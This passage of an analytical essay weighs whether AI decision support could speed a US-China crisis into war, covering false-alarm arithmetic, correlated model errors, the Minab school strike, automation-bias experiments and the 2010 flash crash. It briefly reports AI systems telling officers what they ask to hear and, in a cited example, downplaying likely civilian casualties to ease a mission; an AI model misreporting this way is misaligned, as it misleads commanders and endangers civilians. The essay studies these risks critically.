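Others expect AI to give decision-makers more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could do this by helping early-warning systems process satellite and radar data faster, although it also lists destabilising uses of AI. In the missile example, faster processing does leave more time before confirmation. AI would add time after confirmation only if it also provided independent evidence sooner, perhaps by detecting a faint radar track that operators would have missed.

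Ford notes that the range and travel time of weapons limit how far AI can speed up a battle. A missile with a 30-minute flight gives its target the same 30 minutes whether or not the target uses AI. This is a good argument against the view that AI shortens all decisions. It is weaker when leaders fear a launch that has not happened yet, because their deadline for deciding then depends on what they expect the other side to do.

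In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation makes a different case for AI. He proposes a model of Chinese decision-making that would estimate how Beijing might react to an American strike. In his hypothetical example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several, and people would still make the decision.

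Peters does not claim that his model would lengthen decision time, but planners could run it in peacetime and begin a crisis with some of the thinking already done. Nobody could check its percentages, however, because there is no record of American attacks on Chinese bases to compare them with. In his example, the total chance of a nuclear response is 12 percent, and a president might well refuse the strike at that figure but approve it at 1 percent. The model could still help planners find reactions they had overlooked, which does not require percentages.

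The CSIS exercises with 29 experienced players provide some evidence on how people behave. The organisers scripted the rival's moves so that the crisis worsened over three rounds, from a maritime dispute to limited missile strikes and then to attacks on satellites, warning radars and airfields. One group knew the extent of the rival's AI and the other did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, the group that did not know chose significantly stronger conventional attacks, but CSIS made about half a dozen comparisons, so this one difference could be due to chance.

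Both groups of players in the CSIS exercises said they wanted more surveillance of the rival, although they realised that the rival's warning software might misread the extra aircraft and sensors. They also looked for ways to slow the crisis and allow time for diplomacy. Some of those who knew about the rival's AI considered attacking its decision systems, partly to give people time to respond. This suggests that experienced officials try to gain time when they can. However, the exercises do not test whether AI shortens decision time, because CSIS did not vary how much time the players had or give them a faster analyst.

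### When rivalry uses up the saved time

The ship example shows how both sides of the dispute can be right. AI saves the commander nine hours, which turns a two-hour shortage into seven hours of thinking time. Now suppose the commander has not sent the warship ahead and believes that a Chinese escort, guided by equally fast software, will reach the freighter at hour 28. To finish boarding before then, the commander has to give the order by hour 12. Decision time has fallen from 24 hours to 12, but the steps before a decision take 17 hours even with AI. The commander is now five hours short, compared with two hours short when there was no AI and no fear of an escort.

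This can happen whenever the commander believes there is an escort, even if none exists, and secrecy about the PLA's software makes that belief hard to test. Better analysis could also correct the belief, for example by showing that the nearest Chinese warship is three days away. So the first premise holds when AI makes leaders expect a faster rival and they lose more time to that expectation than their own analysis saves. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real US-China crisis.

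Officials are most likely to use saved time for thinking when something physical fixes the deadline and waiting carries little risk. Examples are a freighter with no escort coming and a government whose submarines could survive a first strike. It also helps if officials decide in advance to use the saved hours for verification. Hegseth's strategy encourages the opposite, because it measures how fast a project moves through its cycle, and a commander who uses seven spare hours to check a report will look slow by that measure.

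## Why a confident AI warning can be wrong

In the freighter example, software interprets the intelligence in an hour and the commander then spends ten hours checking the result. The checking is needed because even when software is very accurate, most of its alarms are false if the thing it looks for is rare. If most alarms were correct, the argument's second premise, that checking does not speed up as much as analysis, would hardly matter.

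### Accurate software, mostly false alarms

Suppose software screens 100,000 ships, and one ship in 1,000 carries banned weapons. The software catches 99 percent of the ships with weapons and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for any rare danger.

| | With weapons | Without weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
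| Not flagged | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged ships carry weapons, so an alert is right about 9 percent of the time. Harmless ships are so common that 1 percent of them still outnumber the dangerous ones by ten to one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

*odds after an alert = odds before × (chance of an alert if the danger is real ÷ chance of an alert if it is not)*

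Before the alert, the odds that a ship is carrying weapons are 1 to 999. An alert is 99 times as likely for a ship with weapons as for one without, so the odds after the alert are 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.

Catching more of the dangerous ships would barely help. If the software caught all of them, an alert would still be right only 9 percent of the time. If it wrongly flagged one harmless ship in 1,000 instead of one in 100, an alert would be right half the time. But an error rate measured in tests may not hold in the field. According to Pentagon figures first published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, while human analysts identified 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The figures are too old to describe Maven today, but they show how much conditions can affect accuracy.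 If the false-alarm rate in the ship example rose from 1 percent to 5, an alert would be right only 2 percent of the time.

The software is still useful, because it has cut 100,000 ships to 1,098 that somebody has to check. At an hour each, those checks would take one analyst more than half a working year, and screening more ships makes the queue longer.

Danger is less rare in a crisis, which can make an alert more likely to be right. If one ship in ten carried weapons, the same alert would be right about 92 percent of the time, so nobody can judge an alert from the software's accuracy alone. However, a crisis also makes harmless behaviour look more suspicious, as captains change course and navies hold exercises. If the software wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless ships in these conditions, the alert would be right only 52 percent of the time. Nobody knows the starting odds of a surprise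 nuclear attack on another nuclear power, because none has happened. Leaders have to guess, and if they guess high because the same software alarmed them the day before, they are counting one piece of evidence twice.

### When a second report adds nothing

If a second, equally accurate system also flags the ship, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the odds that the ship carries weapons rise by another factor of 99. The probability goes from 9 percent to 91. But the two systems may make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same data. The table assumes that the second system still catches 99 percent of ships with weapons.

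| Evidence | Chance that the ship carries weapons |
|---|---|
| No alert | 0.1% |
| One alert | 9% |
| Two alerts with unrelated errors | 91% |
| Two alerts, with a tenth of the first system's false alarms repeated by the second | 50% |
| Two alerts, with half of them repeated | 16% |
| Two alerts, with all of them repeated | 9% |

Even a small overlap in false alarms makes agreement between two systems much less reliable. If the second system repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, two alerts together are no more likely to be right than wrong. An official who sees two agencies agree cannot tell from the agreement alone which row of the table applies.

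Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders decide in crises, warned in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI could hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which almost certainly summarises the same essay, predicts that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will rely on the same underlying models, built from overlapping data. Their assessments could then all agree without being independent, a danger the essay calls "synthetic consensus".

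This is a prediction about the agencies, and no one yet knows how often their models would share errors. The mechanism is sound, though, and does not require a shared model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that an adversary could feed such systems misleading inputs, such as spoofed sensor data. The same decoy could mislead two models from different companies. A second model therefore protects against some errors, but fewer than a second source of evidence would.

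### What a single probability hides

The essay's main example is the meeting before the May 2011 raid at which Barack Obama's advisers assessed whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had seen much the same intelligence but gave different estimates. The essay imagines an AI system combining their views into a 63.7 percent probability that bin Laden was there. Obama would have had a more precise number but known less about why his advisers disagreed.

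An average can hide disagreement. Suppose five advisers give estimates of 95, 80, 65, 40 and 40 percent. The average is 64 percent, the same as if all five had said 64. But one of the doubters may know that a key witness has lied before, and a president who hears only the average will not think to ask. Reporting the figure as 63.7 makes this worse, since nobody could defend the difference between 63.7 and 62.

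A president must decide whether to approve a raid, and averaging several people's estimates can help because it often cancels out some of their individual errors. It cancels much less when everyone has read the same file. Including the range of estimates, with the reasons for the highest and lowest, would add one paragraph to the briefing and show the president what to examine.

Fluent prose can hide disagreement in the same way. Suppose a port official doubts that a freighter loaded anything unusual, an image analyst cannot tell, and an informant is certain that it carries weapons. A language model asked for a short summary may write that the freighter is probably carrying weapons. That wording might be defensible, but it doesn't show the reader that the claim depends on one informant. Human staff write summaries like this too, but a reader can phone them and ask what they left out.

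The wording of a request also affects the answer. An officer who asks for evidence that the freighter carries weapons will get a list of evidence that it does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this kind of agreeableness as one way decision-support systems could fail. Their example is a system that plays down likely civilian casualties because a higher estimate would complicate the mission.

### How AI output could reach a nuclear decision

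Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, thinks governments are focusing on the wrong part of the nuclear system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal launch procedures. But he considered its use in neighbouring systems all but certain, and warned that it could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, which they might not know AI had shaped.

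An invented example shows how this could happen. An image-recognition model labels a convoy in western China as probable missile launchers. A language model includes the label in a daily summary but drops the word "probable". An analyst uses the summary in an assessment of China's readiness, and the president's briefer quotes the assessment. If the president asks, an aide can truthfully say that AI plays no part in the nuclear warning system, even though the assessment relies partly on an AI model's label.

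Small errors add up along such a chain. If each of four steps is right 95 percent of the time, and any one error makes the final briefing wrong, the briefing is right about 81 percent of the time. People also made mistakes at every step before AI, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may differ little from past ones. The bigger difference is that readers may not know which steps a machine performed, or that it performed several of them.

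Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear planning. In September 2025, he also thought language models were too brittle and opaque for such work. They have improved a great deal since, but disclosure matters however good they are, because officials need to know where a claim came from to judge whether a second report confirms it. Shanahan warns that a real crisis may leave no time to ask, so someone would have to attach this information to the assessment beforehand.

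### The school in Minab

The American missile strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war relied on an outdated record. Later reports indicate that an analyst had noticed the fence between the school and the base, although early accounts suggested that US intelligence had missed it. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the analyst recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes.

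Commanders reportedly had a warning too. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database alerts about badly outdated intelligence on possible targets in Iran. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts seem to have concerned the age of the records rather than this particular building, and such alerts are easy to dismiss if they appear on many targets. The analyst's observation was specific, but it apparently never reached the people choosing what to strike.

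Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it probably reflected a common human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes a September Bloomberg report that cited officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

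Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* also relays Bloomberg's report that work on target lists took staff minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, and that no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. All three Indian outlets were relaying Bloomberg on these points, so their agreement is not independent evidence for what Bloomberg's unnamed officials said.

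The March and September accounts can both be true. People made the original error years before the war, and too much trust in Maven could explain why nobody caught it. Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. Officials told Bloomberg that staff took a lack of warnings from Maven as reassurance, while CNN's sources said commanders received warnings and overrode them. Both could have happened in different offices.

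It is also unclear how large a role AI played in selecting targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In a July letter to Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine's office (2026) referred to target lists drawn up in advance, which would leave less for software to select on the day.

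No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or misidentified the building. It is also unclear whether the strike would have been avoided without AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls the US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in October 2015, which killed at least 42 people about a year and a half before the Pentagon set up Project Maven. The reports support only a narrower conclusion, that Maven was part of a hurried targeting process that relied on a false record, and that some of the people involved may have expected Maven to do a check it did not do.

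### How fast checking can go

Minab partly counts against the premise that checking stays slow. The evidence that could have saved the school had existed for years, and software can compare two databases quickly. According to Zee News, Palantir has since given Maven tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and they have already found some. If every entry includes the date of its last image and the name of its source, software can find the stale ones in seconds.

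New evidence, such as the satellite pass in the freighter example, takes longer to obtain, and AI may even slow the process. In a Taiwan crisis imagined by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), leaders are unsure whether an inflammatory video is real, because China could have faked it with AI. Even if they proved it false, public anger might already have left them few options.

Analysts also need to state how uncertain their assessment is and what they do not know. Speakers on a panel described in the University of Virginia's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* worried that AI would favour quick and recent information over such qualifications. Wayne McCool, a former senior intelligence official, was more hopeful that it could help with confidence levels if experts built it into their work properly. He may be right, if someone compares the system's stated confidence with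 how often it is correct. A record of such comparisons could build up quickly for ship inspections, but not for surprise nuclear attacks.

Finally, someone has to be free to object to a wrong warning. Cyprus Mail's *Three reinforcing forces why nobody stopped the Iran war* (2026) describes how Dan Caine, the top US military officer, reportedly thought the war a terrible idea but only listed its risks to the president. Other advisers also kept quiet, each assuming that someone better placed would speak, and the group took the silence for agreement. This is one commentator's reading of accounts by colleagues, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's experience suggests a more concrete reason for silence. In 2025 its analysts contradicted Donald Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and its director later lost his job. After Minab, according to Cohen, commanders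 did not order the agency's usual full review. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, while a US official said that an independent investigation had replaced the review.

AI could supply some of the missing objections. The essay on presidential advice proposes a "benevolent antagonist" that builds the strongest competing explanation and separates facts from inferences. The Carnegie Endowment thinks AI could challenge leaders' assumptions but could also make groupthink worse. A model can write a good counterargument in seconds, without the career risk a human adviser might face. But commanders who bypassed a database alert could also bypass the model's counterargument.

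The second premise is therefore strongest when the missing fact is outside the files, such as a hidden cargo or the intentions of leaders in Beijing. It is weaker when the answer is already in a database, since AI can speed up that search as much as the original analysis. Minab also shows a danger besides slow checking. The United States chose when the war would begin, so no incoming missile forced a quick decision, but commanders reportedly still decided that they could not wait.

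## Whether people over-rely on machine advice

The third premise is that leaders who have no time to check an AI's advice will defer to it. Deferring is sensible if the advice is usually right, so experiments on over-reliance have to count people's mistakes. People show automation bias when they follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert. The same people can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that is right. The war in the PRISM story depends on automation bias, because leaders on both sides accept wrong estimates of the enemy's intentions.

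### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most of these ten rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its training and testing, and whether its opinion was right.

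People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate their understanding. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails.

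Over-reliance peaked close to the average score for AI knowledge and experience, which was low. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A minister who uses a chatbot at work but has never studied how it functions would probably be near the peak.

These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance rather than over-reliance. Participants also did barely better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when chance would have given them 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The clearest sign that knowledge helps comes from participants who did poorly in practice. Among them, those with the least AI background were right about half the time when they changed an answer, and those with the most were right nearly 70 percent of the time.

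Advice from a fully trained human analyst changed people's answers more often than advice from a fully tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still in training, people followed the algorithm more often than the human. In the PRISM story, the United States deploys EARS before testing is complete, and this result suggests that officials might discount its advice less than they would a human trainee's.

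### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their figures on advice come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

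| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not take right AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also took more notice of how well tested the adviser was, as a careful user should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young public hardly distinguished between the two.

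The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They were much better at recognising aircraft, and someone who knows the answer has less reason to listen to bad advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and AI background. But they could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which many people used a chatbot for the first time. They argue that the delay doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but the experiment is about people's attitudes to AI, which do depend on their knowledge of technology. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove military training made the difference.

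The last row of the table is doubtful. It seems to show that both groups were far more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, which would count heavily against the premise. Kahn and colleagues write that they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But they counted 516 rounds, nearly all of the 524 or so in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and advice in four rounds out of nine). So the 44 percent probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The same problem would make the figures for wrong advice too low, because they would include people who had made the AI's mistake before seeing its advice.

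The experiment also could not test whether people mistakenly trust information when a system gives no alert about it. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly made this mistake before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

### Soldiers who trusted people more

Evidence from serving personnel contradicts the premise more strongly. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

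Shereshevsky (2026), one of three investigators, describes what appears to be the same research in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

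The participants and the screen in front of them were realistic, so the results are serious evidence against the view that soldiers simply approve whatever the computer proposes. But the experiments mainly compare trust in software with trust in people, and an officer can trust an algorithm less than a colleague and still trust it too much. The dangers are also different in a crisis with China. The harm from acting on a false report is obvious when a strike would kill many civilians, but a commander who thinks missiles may be on their way could be more afraid of ignoring a true report.

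Detail helps if officers use it to check the recommendation, but a language model can produce convincing detail for a false claim, and the experiments do not show that officers would notice the error.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reports, by contrast, that AI advice made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The researchers attribute this to participants' apparent confidence in what they could see for themselves. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about national leaders, who cannot see a convoy in western China and depend on what others report.

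Senior American officers also express some caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute article about the same survey, reports nearly one hundred usable responses. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of a new military AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 when people shared control. Average trust was 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian deaths.

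Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, so they were less wary of the kind of use that could produce a false warning. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no significant difference to their trust. This is mild evidence against fear of a rival's AI making officers trust their own more, although they could still use it to keep up.

The survey measures what officers say about their trust, not what they do with a recommendation, and Lushenko notes that it could not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Lushenko (2023) also warned, in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers may approve systems they distrust, and called this "a serious problem". Younger people may be less wary. The Modern War Institute article reports that nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities,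 who took the same survey in November 2023, trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly if these contributed a lot to the mission. This is hard to reconcile with the caution of the West Point cadets, unless people are more careful when judging a particular recommendation than when answering a general question about trust.

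### Following a chatbot to the wrong answer

A chatbot gives reasons for its answers and can reply to doubts. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used one to study what they call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

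Participants could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. They did not know that hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer on a random selection of the puzzles. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and adopted about 80 percent of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

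The 80 percent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. The fall from 46 percent to 31.5 percent is a fairer measure of the harm, and means that people got about one more puzzle in seven wrong when the chatbot was faulty.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, their success rate was 33 percent, compared with 47 percent for people with no time limit. But they followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72 percent of the time, about as often as people with no limit, who did so 75 percent of the time. If officials behave the same way, giving them longer to decide will not reduce over-reliance unless they use the time to check the machine's advice.

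In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20 percent. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

Later work suggests that feedback helps people judge when to rely on an AI assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the assistants that were always right 67 percent of the time and those that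 were always wrong 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the assistants that were always wrong persuaded participants 48 percent of the time.

Jones and colleagues also found that a record of good advice increased people's trust in an AI more than their trust in a human adviser. Officials could therefore learn to trust a system in peacetime, on questions with known answers, and still trust it in a crisis, when they may not learn the correct answer until after they have acted. The participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on, since people who answered without help did about as well as if they had guessed. But leaders trying to work out a rival's intentions may be in much the same position.

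*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who receive AI advice become less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This matters in a crisis because the best response to a warning is sometimes to say that nobody knows yet, and an adviser who says so gives a leader a reason to wait.

### When better systems make people less careful

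More accurate software does not necessarily stop people from over-relying on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. A person who checks a hundred recommendations and finds only one mistake will probably check the next hundred less carefully.

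Less checking can still mean fewer uncaught mistakes if the system is more accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system is wrong in ten cases out of a hundred and its users catch six of the mistakes. Another is wrong in only one case out of a hundred, but its users have stopped checking and catch nothing. Four mistakes get past the first group, and one gets past the second.

A hundred correct answers are a poor reason to trust the next one if those cases were easy and the next is hard. A system may be excellent at identifying ships but poor at judging why China has moved them, since there are far more ships than crises to practise on. Users who stopped checking its answers because it identified ships so well will be out of practice when they need to question a claim about Chinese intentions. Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. As models improve,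 people will see fewer wrong answers and may become worse at spotting them.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A more cautious description is that the system's data were correct and the crew misjudged them.

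The Vincennes case counts against trusting machines less as a general remedy for bad machine advice, because the crew would probably not have fired if they had given the data more weight. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by trusting software that was wrong. An officer who had learned from the Vincennes to believe the computer would have been more likely to fire on the Tornado. Both crews needed a way to tell whether the machine was right, which a general habit of trusting or distrusting machines could not give them.

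The Vincennes incident also weakens the case for blaming AI for a future flash war, because it shows that frightened people with correct information can misjudge a situation on their own. Better software might prevent some of these mistakes, provided the crew believes it when it contradicts them.

### Why none of this measures heads of government

None of these experiments tested a president, a prime minister or a member of China's Central Military Commission. Horowitz and Kahn partly defend using the general public by arguing that political elites lack the long experience with AI that would lead them to decide differently. But they also note that identifying aircraft is a job for relatively low-level military personnel, not "elites working in the White House".

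The aircraft in the pictures was either friendly or hostile, and the puzzles had correct answers. But when a president has to judge whether Beijing will attack, there may be no correct answer yet, because the leaders there may not have decided. Researchers can't score such a judgment as right or wrong, so even a perfect recording of a real crisis might not show whether the president had trusted the AI too much.

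Leaders may also be harder to persuade. In the aircraft experiment, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, while those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time. This fits Singer's argument that confident politicians will not let a machine decide for them. However, the participants had just seen how good they were at the task, whereas a president's confidence may come from winning elections, which doesn't show skill at reading Chinese military movements.

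Finally, leaders have advisers, who can object to a doubtful claim or repeat it. Participants in the experiments decided alone and knew whether their advice came from a machine, but a president would usually hear an AI's conclusion from a person, perhaps after several others had passed it on.

### How an organisation can over-rely when no individual does

An organisation's rules can give a machine too much weight. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and an operator who followed them would show no bias. Horowitz and Kahn, for example, attribute two accidents involving Patriot units in 2003, which killed three people in all, partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

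Israel's Lavender program may be another example. It gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to consider each proposed target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders set that level too low, the army will attack the wrong people even if every operator applies it correctly.

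An organisation can also lose track of which claims came from a machine. The NZ Herald reports that several officers in the Israeli intelligence division had long worried that machine learning concealed flaws. Reports to senior leaders omitted how the intelligence had been derived, so the leaders could not tell whether a conclusion came from a human analyst or a program.

Suppose a language model writes that a freighter has loaded missile parts. The officer who asked for the summary pastes the sentence into a standard intelligence report, with a serial number and a classification marking. A reviewer checks that the report is complete and consistent with earlier ones, and assumes that the officer has seen the evidence. The officer assumes that the reviewer will catch any mistake. The commander trusts the report as much as earlier reports in the same format, which deserved that trust when a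 person vouched for every sentence. Only the officer knows that a machine was involved, and nobody has knowingly trusted it too much. The false report on a Chinese ship in spring 2026 raises the same question of whether this counts as over-reliance on machine advice.

Each signature on such a report makes it look better checked than it is. The commander sees three signatures whether three people checked a claim independently or one checked it and the other two relied on that person. If each checker catches half of all mistakes, three independent checks let through one mistake in eight, while a single check lets through half.

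A familiar format also removes the protection that distrust of AI might provide. The Israeli personnel were more cautious about software than about human intelligence officers in an experiment where they were told which was which. Without that label, they would presumably have trusted the software's claim as much as a colleague's. An armed force whose officers distrust AI could therefore still act on its mistakes, because the officers cannot tell from their reports which claims came from AI.

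## How automated systems react to each other: the 2010 flash crash

When a commander moves ships because of a false report, the other side's software will correctly report a real movement. The argument's fourth premise is that responses become warnings in this way, so one mistake can grow even if nobody makes another. The 2010 flash crash, the stock market crash that gave flash war its name, is the best-documented case of automated systems driving each other to a result that none of their owners wanted.

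### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The main account is a joint report by the SEC, which regulates US stock markets, and the CFTC, which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's central passages and analyses the trading records behind it.

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. On an afternoon when prices were already dropping, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed.

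| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | E-mini prices fall by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange halts E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices soon start to recover |
| 2:47 | The Dow Jones share index is 9.16 percent below the previous day's close |
| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, which cost $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
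| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its price before the drop |

The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, it would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means many buyers, but volume also rises when programs pass the same contracts back and forth. The regulators warned that high volume is an unreliable sign of how easily a market can absorb sales, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

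At first, other traders absorbed them, including high-frequency traders, firms whose programs can react in a fraction of a second. But these firms and the other short-term dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell, so they soon had to sell again. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

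By 2:45:28 Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050. Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate on behalf of the futures exchange that, in the last moments before the halt, several traders sold 1,100 contracts and the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second.

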